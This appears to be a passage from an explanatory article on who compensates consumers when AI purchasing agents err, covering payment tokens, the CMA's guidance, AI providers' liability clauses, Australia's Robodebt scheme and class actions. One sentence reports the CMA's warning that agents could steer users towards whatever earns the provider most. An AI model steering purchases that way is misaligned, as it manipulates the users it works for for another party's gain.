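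In 2025 both card networks introduced systems for purchases by agents. An approved agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that can carry limits set by the customer. Google proposed a protocol that adds signed records of what the customer asked for and what she approved. Meta is developing another, called Poppy, with the customer service company Sierra. According to Hong, it covers how an agent identifies itself to a business and gets its user's permission.

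If Priya had signed a record that said "York, 12–14 June, up to £200", anyone could see that a booking for the following weekend broke her instructions. A record that said only "the wedding weekend" would help much less. Even if the record showed that the assistant was at fault, somebody would still have to decide which company refunds her. A final confirmation screen showing the dates might have prevented the mistake. When Scalable Capital, a German bank, let users connect AI assistants in August 2026, it required users to approve each trade and did not allow the assistants to make payments.

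Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examines these purchases in its 2026 paper *Agentic AI and Consumers*. The CMA welcomes agents that save people time and find better deals, but warns that agents could make mistakes or steer users towards whatever earns the provider the most. It holds that existing consumer law applies, and that a business is responsible for an agent it uses much as it is for its staff. If the hotel's own booking agent had given Priya the wrong dates, she would have a good complaint against the hotel. Because her own assistant made the mistake, she has to rely on what its provider owes her.

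Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers. This could help 50,000 people with the same problem but is unlikely to help one person with an unusual one, because the CMA chooses which cases to pursue.

### What AI companies' terms promise

A provider's terms of use usually contain four clauses that matter to someone like Priya. The table compares them with British consumer law, assuming her assistant counts as a service.

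| Clause | What the provider wants | What the law allows |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | To supply the assistant "as is", with no promise that it works properly | The provider cannot exclude its duty to take reasonable care |
| Liability cap | To limit what it pays, whatever the loss | A cap cannot stop her recovering the price she paid, and a higher cap must be fair; no cap applies to death or injury caused by negligence |
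| Indemnity | To make the customer repay it if someone else sues over her use | The clause must be fair |
| Refund policy | To keep subscription fees | She may be entitled to a price reduction if the service was poor |

OpenAI's 2025 terms for consumers outside Europe limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. A customer who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore claim up to $240, which would cover a hotel room but not a mistaken transfer of $5,000. The terms also made fees non-refundable unless the law required a refund, and a refund of one month's fee would return only $20.

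Indemnities matter more to businesses, since a provider that had to pay for the dairy's milk could use one to recover the money from the café chain. Large AI companies also indemnify their business customers, but mainly against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. A café chain is much more likely to need protection against a bad order than against a copyright claim.

EU law does not enforce a standard term against a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at her expense. British law has a similar test. A clause that made Priya pay for every mistake by an assistant she could not inspect looks open to challenge. British businesses have weaker protection, since many of the terms they sign need only be reasonable, and a court will consider their bargaining power. American courts can refuse to enforce extremely one-sided terms, but standards vary by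 state.

In practice, a company can leave an invalid clause in its terms despite these laws, and a customer who reads that the provider accepts no responsibility may not bother to complain. Consumer groups and regulators can challenge such clauses without waiting for a customer to sue. Even if a court struck out every unfair term, Priya would still have to show that the provider had been careless, which a single wrong booking doesn't prove.

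### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly complaint routes can work when one faulty system harms hundreds of thousands of people. The system followed fixed rules rather than using AI, and its central error was simple arithmetic that any official could have checked.

Australia pays many benefits according to what a person earns every two weeks. The Robodebt system took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year unless they supplied other evidence. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the other six had earned A$2,000 every two weeks while working and nothing while on benefits. The system averaged this to A$1,000 every two weeks for the whole year, calculated that the government had overpaid her and issued a demand for repayment. She then had to find payslips that might be several years old to prove it wrong.

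| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | The government tests the scheme and then expands it |
| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal find that averaged income does not prove a debt |
| November 2019 | The government concedes in court that a debt claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful, and stops relying on averaging alone |
| May 2020 | The government announces refunds |
| June 2021 | A court approves a A$112 million settlement on top of the refunds |
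| July 2023 | A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, calls the scheme "neither fair nor legal" |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay a further A$475 million to settle |

According to the court that approved the 2021 settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. If those 381,000 had shared that settlement equally, each would have received less than A$300 before legal costs were deducted. Someone who received a demand in 2016 could have waited four years for a refund and nine years for the larger settlement.

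People could ask for a review and appeal to the tribunal for free, but they had to find old payslips, and they often had little money or time. The worst failure was that the government did not learn from complaints. When the tribunal ruled against it, officials often cancelled that person's debt and did not appeal. The decisions were not made public, so other people could not rely on them, and the government kept sending the same demands. A company could likewise quietly refund the few customers who complain about a faulty agent without fixing the agent.

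The refunds themselves worked better. The government already had most people's details and generally repaid them without making them apply. An AI provider that discovers a bad update could likewise search its logs for every booking the update affected and refund all 50,000 customers, including those who hadn't noticed. This would reach far more people than a complaint form that one customer in a hundred fills in.

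### Collective actions

Robodebt's victims won both settlements through a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Collective actions like this are lawsuits, but most of the people they compensate never have to appear in court. If 50,000 customers lost £180 each and a successful case cost £2 million, each would still receive £140 after costs.

In the EU, approved consumer organisations can seek compensation for consumers under a 2020 directive, which covers breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act, among other laws. Each country decides whether people must opt in to an action or are included unless they opt out. The directive covers only consumers, so the dairy and the caterer could not use it. In England, actions that include people automatically are limited to competition law. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim for the same sum for each of millions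 of iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked, because the claimant had not shown what each had suffered.

American class actions usually include everyone who doesn't opt out, but many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time. The Supreme Court upheld a clause like this in 2011, in a case about a $30 charge on mobile phones. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers also included such a clause, although new users had 30 days to reject it.

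Agents' errors can also be hard to challenge in a class action, because the members must share a common question. A bad update that moved every booking forward by a week would provide one. But if 50,000 people gave an assistant different instructions and it misread each one differently, a judge might have to examine every conversation, and the case would probably fail.
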